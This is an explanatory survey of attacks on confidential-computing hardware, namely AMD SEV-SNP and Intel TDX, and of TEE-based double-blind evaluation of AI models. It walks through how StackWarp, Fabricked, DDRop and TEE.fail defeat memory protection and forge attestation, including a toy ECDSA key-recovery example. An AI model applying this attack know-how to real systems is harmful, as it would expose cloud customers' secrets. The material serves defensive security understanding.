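Confidential virtual machines have failed in similar ways. A running program keeps temporary values, and the addresses it should return to, in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current position there. A shortcut in the processor, called the stack engine, adds up small changes to the pointer so that each instruction does not have to wait for the one before it.

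In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues discovered an undocumented setting on AMD processors that switches the stack engine on and off for a whole core. They found it by changing processor settings on one thread while checking for wrong results in a protected guest on the other. If the hypervisor changes the setting while the guest is using its stack, the guest's stack pointer shifts by a distance that the attacker can choose. They observed single shifts of up to 640 bytes. The guest then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong part of its program, even though the hypervisor never sees the guest's memory in readable form. AMD had assumed that a setting available to the host could not change what a guest computes.

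The team demonstrated that they could recover a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature, log in to a guest without the correct password, obtain administrator rights inside it, and run their own code in its kernel. A hospital that rented such a machine would have received a valid attestation report, because the attack takes place after startup and changes none of the measured software.

All eight processors the researchers tested, from the first Zen generation to Zen 5, had the underlying fault. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 server series as affected by CVE-2025-29943, but not the older 7001 and 7002. AMD probably left out the older chips because they do not support SEV-SNP, so it had made no promise about them that the attack could break. AMD's severity score of 4.6 out of 10 is harder to defend, because AMD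 rated the flaw as having no effect on confidentiality, although the researchers used the flaw to steal a private key.

New microcode fixes the flaw. Turning off hyperthreading also prevents it, with some loss of speed. The Hacker News reported that Zhang recommended this as a temporary measure for CVMs with particularly high integrity requirements.

CacheWarp (2023), a precursor to StackWarp from the same institute, let a hostile host undo selected memory writes, so that a guest kept running with outdated values. AMD mitigated it with microcode on Zen 3 and fixed it on Zen 4.

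### Fabricked, Mior and the missing access table

SEV-SNP depends on the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every memory page. The AMD Secure Processor fills in this table when protection starts, writing to memory over Infinity Fabric, AMD's network connecting the parts of the chip. The fabric needs routing rules that suit the motherboard, and the BIOS sets some of them. AMD treats the BIOS as hostile, so the rules have to be locked before the Secure Processor relies on them.

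*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) describes two faults that together defeat this arrangement. First, the Secure Processor did not check that the BIOS had locked the rules. Second, the BIOS could not change the rules for ordinary memory, but the fabric applied the rules for attached devices first when a request came from the Secure Processor. A hostile host could therefore send the Secure Processor's writes to an address that nothing responded to. The fabric discarded the writes, startup finished without an error, and the table kept whatever contents the hypervisor had put there.

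The researchers used this on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip, in two ways. First, they turned on debugging, which lets the host read and change a guest's memory. The attestation report shows whether a guest permits debugging, but they turned it on after the guest had passed attestation. In 1,006 trials, this took two attempts on average and less than two milliseconds, and the guest could not detect it. Second, they started an altered guest and gave it the recorded measurement of a harmless one. Every time, the Secure Processor signed a report that described the harmless software. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, but not physical access.

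AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on April 14, describes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, as affecting "some Zen 5-based products". It also lists new firmware for the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004, which belong to the two earlier generations, so customers with those machines should install it too.

Mior, which the same research group published in November 2026, targets the same table by a different method. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team believes that the Secure Processor reads values back after writing them to check that they arrived. Discarding the writes would fail this check, but the check does not show where a value was stored. The researchers therefore redirected the writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which returned the correct values. *Mior* (2026) explains that the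 startup checks passed while critical protections stayed uninitialized.

The team again switched on debugging in a guest that prohibited it, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts, and also forged attestation reports. AMD's optional ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack. Mior requires a suitable device and control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which a company that owns the server can easily arrange. The researchers tested only the EPYC 9135 but consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected.

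Three other attacks involved the Secure Processor. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already corrupted the table on Zen 3, 4 and 5 through a flaw (CVE-2025-0033) that SecurityWeek describes as a race condition while the Secure Processor sets the table up. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the Secure Processor misuse its privileges over the fabric. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde) made it work with outdated copies of data in memory, after which an attacker could read and write inside a fully attested guest.

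### Skyfall and other side channels

Skyfall (CVE-2026-40671), an attack from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, also dates from November 2026. It reads data without altering anything in the guest. A processor's cache has several possible places for each piece of data. To find the right one quickly, AMD's processors predict the place from a short hash of the address and check the full address afterward. When two addresses share a hash, a wrong prediction can briefly select somebody else's data. The processor discards that data, but timing differences can reveal what it was.

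AMD disclosed attacks of this type in July 2025 and issued fixes. *SKYFALL* shows that the fixes left gaps, partly because earlier work had considered only hashes of the virtual addresses that programs use. The processor also makes these hashes from physical addresses and from addresses that only its internal operations use. A hypervisor can deliberately make a guest fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the guest's saved state into the cache. The processor then skips its usual cleanup, and the hypervisor can sample what remains.

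The researchers recovered a guest's register values and a disk encryption key. They also read decrypted microcode updates and protected memory belonging to a server's firmware. To get the key, they modified the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, which a real attacker could not do. They say a hypervisor could instead use SEV-Step, an existing technique for running a guest one instruction at a time. That is plausible but would take more work than the demonstration did.

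| Attack | Chips | Control needed | Demonstrated result | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004, 9005 | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Stolen RSA key, login without password, code in the guest's kernel | Microcode, July 2025 |
| Fabricked | Shown on EPYC 9135; firmware also issued for 7003, 8004, 9004 | Hypervisor and BIOS | Guest memory read and changed, forged reports | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
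| Mior | Shown on EPYC 9135; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | Guest memory read and changed, forged reports | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | EPYC server processors | Hypervisor | Register values and a disk encryption key | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

AMD treats Skyfall as a flaw to repair, but it leaves customers to defend against many other side channels. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks based on cache timing, competition for shared circuits and patterns in ciphertext remain possible under SEV-SNP. These attacks reveal data but cannot change it, and careful programming inside the guest can prevent them. Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks that used ciphertext patterns to recover neural networks' weights and users' inputs. Ciphertext hiding on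 newer chips addresses that channel.

The host can also learn a guest's secrets from the processor's power use. PowerHooK makes the processor repeat small pieces of a guest's work until coarse power readings reveal bytes of an encryption key. AMD replied that this was a new way to exploit known weaknesses. SEV-SNP also has a guest setting that requires the host to disable the power meter, but the customer has to know about it.

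Intel built a defense into TDX against hosts that interrupt a guest after every instruction. The TDX module checked for suspiciously short intervals between interruptions. In 2024, researchers at the University of Lübeck slowed the processor's clock, which made the intervals look normal. Intel then updated the module.

### Intel TDX and the reviews with Google

Researchers have published far fewer software attacks on TDX than on SEV-SNP. According to SecurityWeek, a team at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that a hypervisor could inject misleading interrupts to bypass authentication and gain administrator rights in both Intel's and AMD's CVMs. AMD attributed the flaw to the Linux kernel, which had trusted signals that a hostile host could fake. Later software changes mitigated the flaw.

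In February 2026, Google and Intel published a joint review of TDX 1.5, a version that lets a cloud provider move a running guest to another server. The reviewers found the most serious known software flaw in TDX itself, a race condition in the code that imports the guest (CVE-2025-30513). A hostile host could have used it to change a guest's settings during the move and make the guest debuggable. As with Fabricked, the host could then have read everything in the guest, including secrets the guest had received after passing attestation. The reviewers also found four other vulnerabilities and dozens of lesser weaknesses. Intel fixed the vulnerabilities before the review was published.

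It was the third such project. Google and AMD had published a review of the Secure Processor in 2022 that found multiple vulnerabilities, and Google and Intel had reviewed the first version of TDX in 2023. Google has good reason to take part because it sells confidential computing on both companies' chips. It also gets internal material that independent researchers lack. But Google is an operator, the party these chips are supposed to keep out, so its reviews cannot fully replace work by outsiders.

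AMD also kept a design weakness that the 2022 review had identified. Schlüter and colleagues credit Google's reviewers with first proposing the attack, which switches on a guest's debug mode. The encrypted page that stores this setting has no integrity check of its own, and only the Reverse Map Table keeps the hypervisor from overwriting it. Fabricked disabled the table a few years later, which left the page open to overwriting.

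The number of published attacks does not show that TDX is safer. The Fabricked team wanted to examine Intel's chips too but gave up because Intel's method of checking the memory routing is proprietary and undocumented. They could study AMD's because AMD had published part of its firmware and startup code. In a 2023 review, Google examined what a hostile BIOS could do to TDX and found no weakness, but complained of missing specifications and source code.

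### Patch times and version checks

The fixes arrived fairly quickly. The StackWarp team informed AMD on March 24, 2025, and AMD released microcode 112 days later. For Fabricked, the first firmware followed 115 days after the report. Publication came about ten months after the StackWarp report and eight months after the Fabricked one. This delay gives server makers and cloud providers time to install the updates. But it also means, as Schlüter and colleagues observe, that cloud providers, who may be the attackers, have to hear about a flaw before the customers who may be their victims.

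Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the new firmware. Customers should not need to ask, because the attestation report contains the firmware version numbers. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked lists the minimum value to require for each series. AMD published its bulletin on StackWarp on January 15, 2026, but did not add these values until February 27, so for six weeks customers could not learn from the bulletin how to recognize a patched machine.

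Version checks rest on a chain of hashes. The chip holds a root secret $S_{255}$, and the secret for each lower firmware version is the hash of the one above it:

$$S_{v-1} = H(S_v)$$

Firmware at version 20 receives $S_{20}$. It can calculate the secrets for older versions but not for version 21, because nobody can reverse the hash. This protection lasts only as long as the root secret stays inside the chip.

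Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract that root secret from an EPYC 7003 processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released. WhatsApp reads the patch level from AMD's certificate as a safeguard, but this would not catch such a forgery, because AMD issues certificates for every version and the attacker can calculate the matching key. The attack starts with a flaw in code that is built into the chip and that AMD can't replace. The two later generations do not have this flaw.

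AMD issued a security notice about the first stage of the attack. It considered no action necessary on the second, the extraction of the secret, because an attacker must first exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD overlooks the purpose of the hash chain, which is to contain the damage when someone takes over old firmware. A report from an EPYC 7003 processor can no longer prove that the operator has installed the fixes for StackWarp or Fabricked. An honest operator's machines are as safe as before, but a customer who doesn't want to rely on the operator's honesty should refuse reports from these processors.

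### An unsound approach or a maturing one

Five attacks in 14 months have targeted the way AMD's Secure Processor uses memory, mostly while it is setting up a single table. The Mior team says the flaw it found is unrelated to Fabricked and to AMD's fix for it. Such a series suggests a fault in the design. AMD lets an untrusted BIOS configure the network that its security processor depends on, then tries to detect every harmful configuration, but each new attack has used one that AMD did not foresee.

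Defenders of the technology argue that researchers found these flaws, AMD repaired them, and customers using newer chips can verify the repair remotely. The companies also look for flaws themselves. In February, AMD (2026) published a batch of flaws found by internal and outside audits, including one with a severity of 8.7, higher than its scores for StackWarp or Fabricked. For most customers, the alternative is an ordinary virtual machine, whose operator can read its memory at any time. The Mior team notes that its attack gives a hostile host no new power over such machines.

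No source reports that anyone has used these attacks outside a laboratory. *CVE-2025-54510* (2026), a copy of the public vulnerability record, listed exploitation of Fabricked as "none", but that entry dates from two days after disclosure. The absence of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because an operator who switched on debugging for two milliseconds would leave no sign in the guest, and the operator controls the logs outside it. The laboratory results also do not show how well real clouds would resist. The Fabricked team did not test any clouds, partly because providers restrict firmware changes on rented machines and a failed attempt could have ruined a machine.

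For cloud customers, the defenders have the better argument, because a rogue employee would need control of the hypervisor, and for the most powerful attacks also of the BIOS, on a machine without current patches. That is much harder than copying the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. But the critics are right that AMD's startup process needs a redesign more than another check. They are also right about malicious operators, who need only one unreported flaw. A later patch protects only new data, and a hospital that sent its X-rays to a Zen 5 server in the summer of 2025 cannot find out whether the operator read them.

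## Attacks with physical access to the server

A firmware update can stop a software attack, and attestation lets a customer require the update. Someone who can open the server can instead target the data that passes between the processor and its removable memory modules. They can record or change this data with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot.

Current servers lack the counters and integrity tree of early SGX, so repeated data produces repeated ciphertext, and old ciphertext still decrypts without an error. For some years, the high price of the equipment needed for an attack seemed to make up for these weaknesses. Earlier research put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000, and companies that built products on TEEs often argued that such attacks were possible only in a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues then showed that a memory bus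 could be tapped for less than $1,000.

### Steps toward cheap attacks

Processors protect memory by checking addresses. If two addresses lead to the same memory cells (aliasing) and only one is protected, an attacker can reach the data through the other. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) created aliases by making a memory module report more capacity than it had. Shen and Qin point out that some attacks on memory do not require physical access, because software can sometimes make the necessary change.

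Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks for memory aliases at startup. Battering RAM, a September 2025 attack, gets around this check with an interposer that creates the aliases only after startup. All enclaves on an Intel server share one memory key, so the attacker could read and write any enclave's data in plaintext. AMD gives each guest its own key, but according to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker could still insert a backdoor into a guest without raising suspicion.

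WireTap, which appeared at about the same time, only observes memory traffic. It used repeated ciphertext to extract the key that signs SGX attestation reports. Both interposers worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, but SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM team expected a more advanced interposer to work with DDR5.

| Attack | Published | Method | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
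| BadRAM | December 2024 | False memory capacity creates aliases | No interposer | SEV-SNP's memory protection and attestation defeated |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 interposer creates aliases after startup | Under $50 | SGX memory read and changed, backdoors in AMD guests |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 interposer records traffic | About $1,000 | SGX attestation key stolen |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 interposer records traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX reports forged, signing keys stolen from AMD guests |
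| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 interposer drops writes | $159 | TDX guest's memory read, TDX reports forged |

The figures for the two DDR4 interposers come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The DDRop figure is the cost per unit in a batch of ten, excluding labor and development.

### How TEE.fail reveals a signing key

TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons and recorded the traffic with outdated, secondhand instruments. They tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon system and an AMD Zen 5 system.

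The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which chip makers already assume in their threat models. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, which together have 16 channels, and the equipment can monitor only one channel. The attacker must therefore use the operating system to place the targeted data on that channel and pause the enclave at the right moments.

The attack exploits repeated ciphertext while a program creates a digital signature, without breaking the encryption. ECDSA, a standard signature method, uses a new secret number $k$ for each signature, and anyone who learns $k$ can calculate the permanent signing key. To save time, the program processes $k$ a few bits at a time. It first calculates a small table with one entry for each possible group of bits, then fetches the matching entry for each group in $k$.

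Suppose the groups are two bits long, and the program uses the same working area in memory both to build the table and to fetch entries from it. While the program builds the table, four ciphertexts appear in the working area in a known order:

| Group of bits | Ciphertext in the working area |
|---|---|
| 00 | 7F |
| 01 | A2 |
| 10 | 3C |
| 11 | D9 |

The program then starts signing, and the ciphertexts 3C, D9 and A2 appear in the working area. The attacker cannot decrypt them but can look them up in the table. They stand for 10, 11 and 01, so $k$ is 101101 in binary, or 45.

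The attacker also has the finished signature, which consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$. They satisfy

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = (s k - h)\, r^{-1} \bmod n$$

where $d$ is the signing key, $h$ is the hash of the signed message and $n$ is a public constant. With the toy values $n = 101$, $h = 10$, $r = 13$ and $s = 17$, the attacker gets

$$d = (17 \cdot 45 - 10) \cdot 13^{-1} \equiv 48 \cdot 70 \equiv 27 \pmod{101}$$

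Real keys and ciphertext blocks are much longer, but one signature was enough for the researchers too.

Code whose timing and memory addresses do not depend on secrets is still vulnerable, because the values themselves change the ciphertext. On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its code met this standard. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this, because it hides ciphertext only from the hypervisor, not from someone tapping the wires.

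### Forged reports and borrowed GPUs

On the Intel machine, the researchers attacked an enclave that Intel supplies for attestation. The enclave uses an Intel-certified key to certify the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. With a stolen copy of this key, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and forge any report for software that ran without protection.

The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so requiring the latest patches would not have protected a customer. A forged report would pass all the hospital's checks, and the hospital would send an unprotected program the key that decrypts its X-rays. Guards at the hospital's own cloud provider would not prevent this, because the key used to forge the report could be stolen from an Intel server anywhere.

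AMD's reports are harder to forge this way because the Secure Processor signs them, whereas Intel's attestation enclaves keep their keys in main memory. The AMD keys that Chuang and colleagues extracted belonged to software inside a guest virtual machine.

The team then ran unprotected AI workloads that still passed Nvidia's attestation. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer alongside a forged TDX report, so they did not have to break an Nvidia chip. They targeted dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running ordinary applications in TDX, and defeated the protection of two applications built on it, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. The server's operator could have read every prompt sent to the chat application.

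Blockchain services were especially exposed because many let strangers join with their own servers. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars each month. The researchers showed that a dishonest participant could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of other people's transactions without detection. On Secret, a network for confidential contracts whose currency was worth about $57 million in total, all validating machines share one master key. The researchers obtained that key by reading a private key directly from one machine's enclave, which better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have prevented.

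### How DDRop defeats TDX

For DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues, from three universities and Google, built an interposer that makes the memory module discard selected writes and hides the errors from the processor. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were new.

Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down to suit old laboratory equipment, which made them easier to notice. DDRop's board is small, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker also needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, but has to visit the machine only once, because the rest of the attack runs in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only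 read data from it.

The attack targets TDX's secure page tables, which lie in ordinary memory, encrypted under the guest's key:

1. The attacker starts a protected guest and arranges for a page of memory to hold fake page-table entries, encrypted under that guest's key.
2. The hypervisor gives this page to the TDX module as a new page table for the same guest.
3. The module writes empty entries to clear the page, but the interposer drops those writes.
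4. The processor decrypts the fake entries with the correct key and uses them. The attacker's guest can now reach any address in the machine's memory.

This works every time. The attacker still can't read the hospital's X-rays directly, because the hospital's guest has a different key and its data decrypts to noise. But under TDX's default mode, logical integrity, the attacker can overwrite the guest's settings. The overwritten settings decrypt to random bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning on debugging. After two attempts on average, the hypervisor can copy the guest's memory in plaintext through the debugging interface. It then restores the original settings, and the guest keeps running with no sign of tampering.

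The optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents this because each key produces a different checksum. If the attacker's guest overwrites the hospital's data, the checksum no longer matches. But the attacker can still alter their own guest's records, because the processor makes those changes under the correct key and calculates a correct checksum for them. The dropped writes also cause no mismatch, because the old data still has its old checksum.

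The attacker can therefore start a guest that contains a backdoor and replace its launch measurement with that of the hospital's diagnostic program. The TDX module, which is Intel's own software, then signs a report with the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. Cryptographic integrity protects honest guests that are already running, but a hospital could still send its X-rays to the backdoored guest.

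### Why AMD suffers less from DDRop

DDRop can make an AMD guest keep using outdated data, but the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact on SEV-SNP as more limited but doesn't explain why.

The difference in design probably explains this. On AMD's chips, the hypervisor controls the page tables, and the Reverse Map Table provides a separate check. That table does not belong to any guest, so an attacker cannot prepare fake contents for it under a guest's key, as is possible on TDX. The Secure Processor, rather than a module on the main cores, also takes the launch measurement.

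Outdated data can still do harm, for example if the hospital's program analyzes an old X-ray instead of a new one. CacheWarp let a hostile host carry out a similar attack on AMD guests through software. AMD could fix that with an update, but no simple update can fix DDRop.

### Out of scope for the chip makers

Intel and AMD responded that all the interposer attacks fall outside their threat models. AMD announced no mitigations for TEE.fail, and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* it likewise announced none against attackers who use access to the motherboard to create aliases. Intel declined to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. It pointed out that its 2021 paper on server SGX had already said that the technology does not protect against replay by physical attackers, and advised customers to understand the physical security of the machines they trust.

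The companies published these limits in advance, but many customers had a different impression. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) found more than a dozen organizations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false, and quoted HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, as saying that it is hard for customers to know what they are getting. Chip makers and their customers also promote TEEs for servers at remote sites, where physical access is one of the main threats. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

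Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers and curious administrators, but not when a vendor promises unqualified protection from the operator, who has physical access to the memory slots. A blockchain network that admits any server with a valid report depends on the physical protection that chip makers disclaim, as does an AI company that puts its model on a customer's premises.

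The DDRop team lists several groups who could install an interposer even in a guarded building: technicians and contractors, anyone who can tamper with equipment during delivery, and governments that can compel access. KU Leuven (2025) reports that Battering RAM leaves no trace, so an operator may not find out about an attack afterward.

### Guards, chip lists and proof of location

Physical security is the only defense that fully protects today's hardware from these attacks, because an attacker must reach the server to install an interposer. But an ordinary attestation report does not show where a machine is, so an attacker can run the hospital's program on a server at home and claim that the server belongs to a well-known cloud.

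The simplest defense is for the cloud provider to publish a list of the processors in its buildings and for customers to reject all others. Every Intel and AMD server processor has a unique identifier, which customers can read from its attestation report or the accompanying certificate. The list also limits the damage from TEE.fail, because Intel's certificate links a stolen key to the machine it came from, so an attacker cannot use it to forge a report from a different machine on the list.

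*TEE Anchor* turns such a list into certificates, which an organization can withdraw without waiting for the chip maker. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The paper also suggests that these certificates would prevent relay attacks on attested connections, but this assumes that a program's private keys can leak only through physical attacks, when a software bug can also leak them.

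The chip makers have their own versions. AMD can issue a special signing key to a registered cloud provider, whose reports then show which provider they came from. Intel lets a machine's owner sign a statement that it owns the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for these statements. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke them. If a provider sold a server after two years, the statement would remain valid for another three, and the provider would have to warn its customers by other means. The draft therefore recommends shorter periods.

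*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the processor's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. A dishonest operator could try to pair a report from a machine at home with a TPM report from a real data center. To detect this, the customer compares the startup measurements in the two reports and checks the links between them. The prototype ran on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud. The method does not yet suit AMD's chips, which lack registers for measurements made after launch. It is also slower than checking a list, because a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds to produce its report. The method also exposes customers to any flaws in the TPM.

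All of these methods show whose machine the customer is using, but they do not prove where it is. If someone steals an approved server, its identifier remains valid until the owner notices. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, tries to verify the server's location. Its members can inspect machines in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition to a shared register. This takes a lot of work for each server, but it suits groups that do not want to trust a single company.

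The customer still has to trust whoever guards the building. Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work for Flashbots, accept this. They argue that a cloud provider would lose far more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That is plausible when the machines hold a hospital's X-rays, but less convincing when the secret is worth billions or a government orders the attack. A customer also cannot use these methods if the party it distrusts owns the building.

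### Interposer detection and better encryption

Servers have a poor record of detecting these attacks themselves. Startup checks for memory aliases stopped BadRAM but not Battering RAM, which activates only after the checks finish. A server could have detected TEE.fail from the reduced memory speed, but DDRop runs at full speed. A technician who opens the server might notice an extra board, but a remote customer cannot inspect the hardware. Manufacturers could solder the memory in place to remove the slots, but customers would also need a way to verify this remotely, and an attacker might still be able to tap the chips' pins.

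A lasting solution requires changes to the memory encryption in future processors. Intel recommends cryptographic integrity protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM, and its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors support it. This protection doesn't stop TEE.fail, which alters nothing in memory, and it only partly stops DDRop.

Programmers can make TEE.fail harder on existing machines. The researchers propose storing a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of sensitive data so that the ciphertext never repeats, according to a passage quoted by a reader of Schneier's post. This doubles the memory the data needs, so it is practical for a few keys but not for a large AI model. DDRop would still work, because old data stored with an old counter still decrypts correctly.

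To stop both attacks, the hardware would have to extend the protections of early SGX to a whole server's memory. Chuang and colleagues call for research into stronger encryption at that scale, and expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. Companies that buy servers now should plan to keep them physically secure for as long as they are in use.

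## Evaluating and auditing AI models under mutual secrecy

An outside evaluator testing whether an AI model will help someone build a weapon usually sends questions through the developer's API, the interface that paying customers use. The developer's servers receive every question in readable form. If the questions later end up in training data, the next model may score well only because it has seen them, a problem known as benchmark contamination. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would have to hand over the weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy.

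Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and promises not to log their questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, a paper by Google and its partners, point out that these do not rule out accidents. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data for about half of 31 models. They know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

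The problem will come up more often as outside testing spreads. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). One solution is a host that both sides trust. The US standards agency NIST began serving as such a host in July, testing submitted models on datasets it keeps sealed off (MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). A TEE could replace the trusted host.

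### Running a secret test on a secret model

The procedure resembles the clean room in which two hospitals match their patient lists. Suppose a government institute has 500 secret questions about dangerous pathogens and wants to know how many of them a developer's model would answer helpfully:

1. The developer supplies a mock model with the same interface as the real one, and the institute writes its test program using the mock.
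2. One of them rents a TEE with a GPU. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
3. Both request attestation reports, each with its own nonce, and check the measurements.
4. Each reviews and approves the code that the other wants to run.
5. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the institute its encrypted questions. Only the TEE can decrypt them.
6. The TEE puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and releases the agreed score, say 35 out of 500. It then erases everything and shuts down.

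Reviewing the code is harder here than it was for the hospitals, which could both read the whole program. The developer's code reveals the model's architecture, and the institute's grading code may reveal what the institute is looking for. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose that each side black out its sensitive lines. Software would then check that the hidden lines call only functions from an agreed list. These functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, cannot send data out of the TEE. The institute doesn't learn what the developer's hidden code calculates, but it knows that the code cannot upload the institute's questions.

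The score can still leak information about the test. The developer could submit a second version of the model that refuses any question mentioning anthrax. If the score drops from 35 to 31, four of the questions that the first version answered helpfully mention anthrax. Many such runs would reveal what the test covers, so the parties should limit the number of runs and freeze the model before the first one.

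A single score poses less risk to the developer, because a whole number from 0 to 500 can carry at most $\log_2 501 \approx 9$ bits, while the weights of even a small language model fill several gigabytes. The risk grows if the institute receives the model's full answers or can run new test programs at will.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first practical trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic contributed GPT-2, a public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute contributed five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, as a stand-in for a confidential test. The partners ran the model on an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, with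 an AMD SEV-SNP host in Microsoft's cloud, and relied on Microsoft's and Nvidia's services to check the attestation.

OpenMined's program PySyft handled the approvals. Each organization kept its asset on its own server and published a mock version of it. A researcher wrote the test using the mocks, both organizations approved the code, and the assets traveled to the TEE over encrypted connections. Only the researcher received the result. Neither organization had to show the other its weights or data, but the researcher could see the model's entire architecture. That was harmless with GPT-2 but would be a serious leak with one of Anthropic's models.

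The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. Participants complained of too much technical detail and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

The trial showed that two organizations could complete the procedure, but not that either would trust it with a real secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed this central milestone. The trial was also very small in scale, since even the largest version of GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion parameters, while leading models now have a trillion or more.

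In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that two outside evaluators had used this method with real secrets, testing Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, used prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. The model ran on a single H100 with an Intel TDX host in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves, so the TEE released much more than a score. The paper does not publish the results.

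Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge the shortcuts. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions, because rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source parts would have taken too much work. Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of the guest operating system, and Google's own service verified the attestation report. The prompts were supposed to be hidden from Google, but Google supplied the model, some code that AVERI could not inspect, the machine and the service that verified the machine.

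The paper argues that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. This is too optimistic, because the DDRop attack let someone with access to the server read a TDX guest's memory without Intel's help. AVERI still had to trust Google not to attack its own hardware, but it no longer had to trust Google to avoid every mistake with its logs. Accidental leaks are probably the more common danger.

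NIST is now working with OpenMined on similar evaluations, which it expects to inform voluntary standards.

### Attestable Audits and its cost

A regulator or a customer who was not involved in a test may also want evidence of the result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that publishes it. The TEE runs the test code $T$ on the dataset $D$ and the model $M$, obtains the result $R$ and signs

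$$A_{\text{audit}} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(M),\, H(T),\, H(D),\, R\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. The signed statement goes into a transparency log. Anyone can see which result belongs to which hashes, but the weights and questions stay secret. The test code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the TEE, so that it cannot interfere with the program that does the signing.

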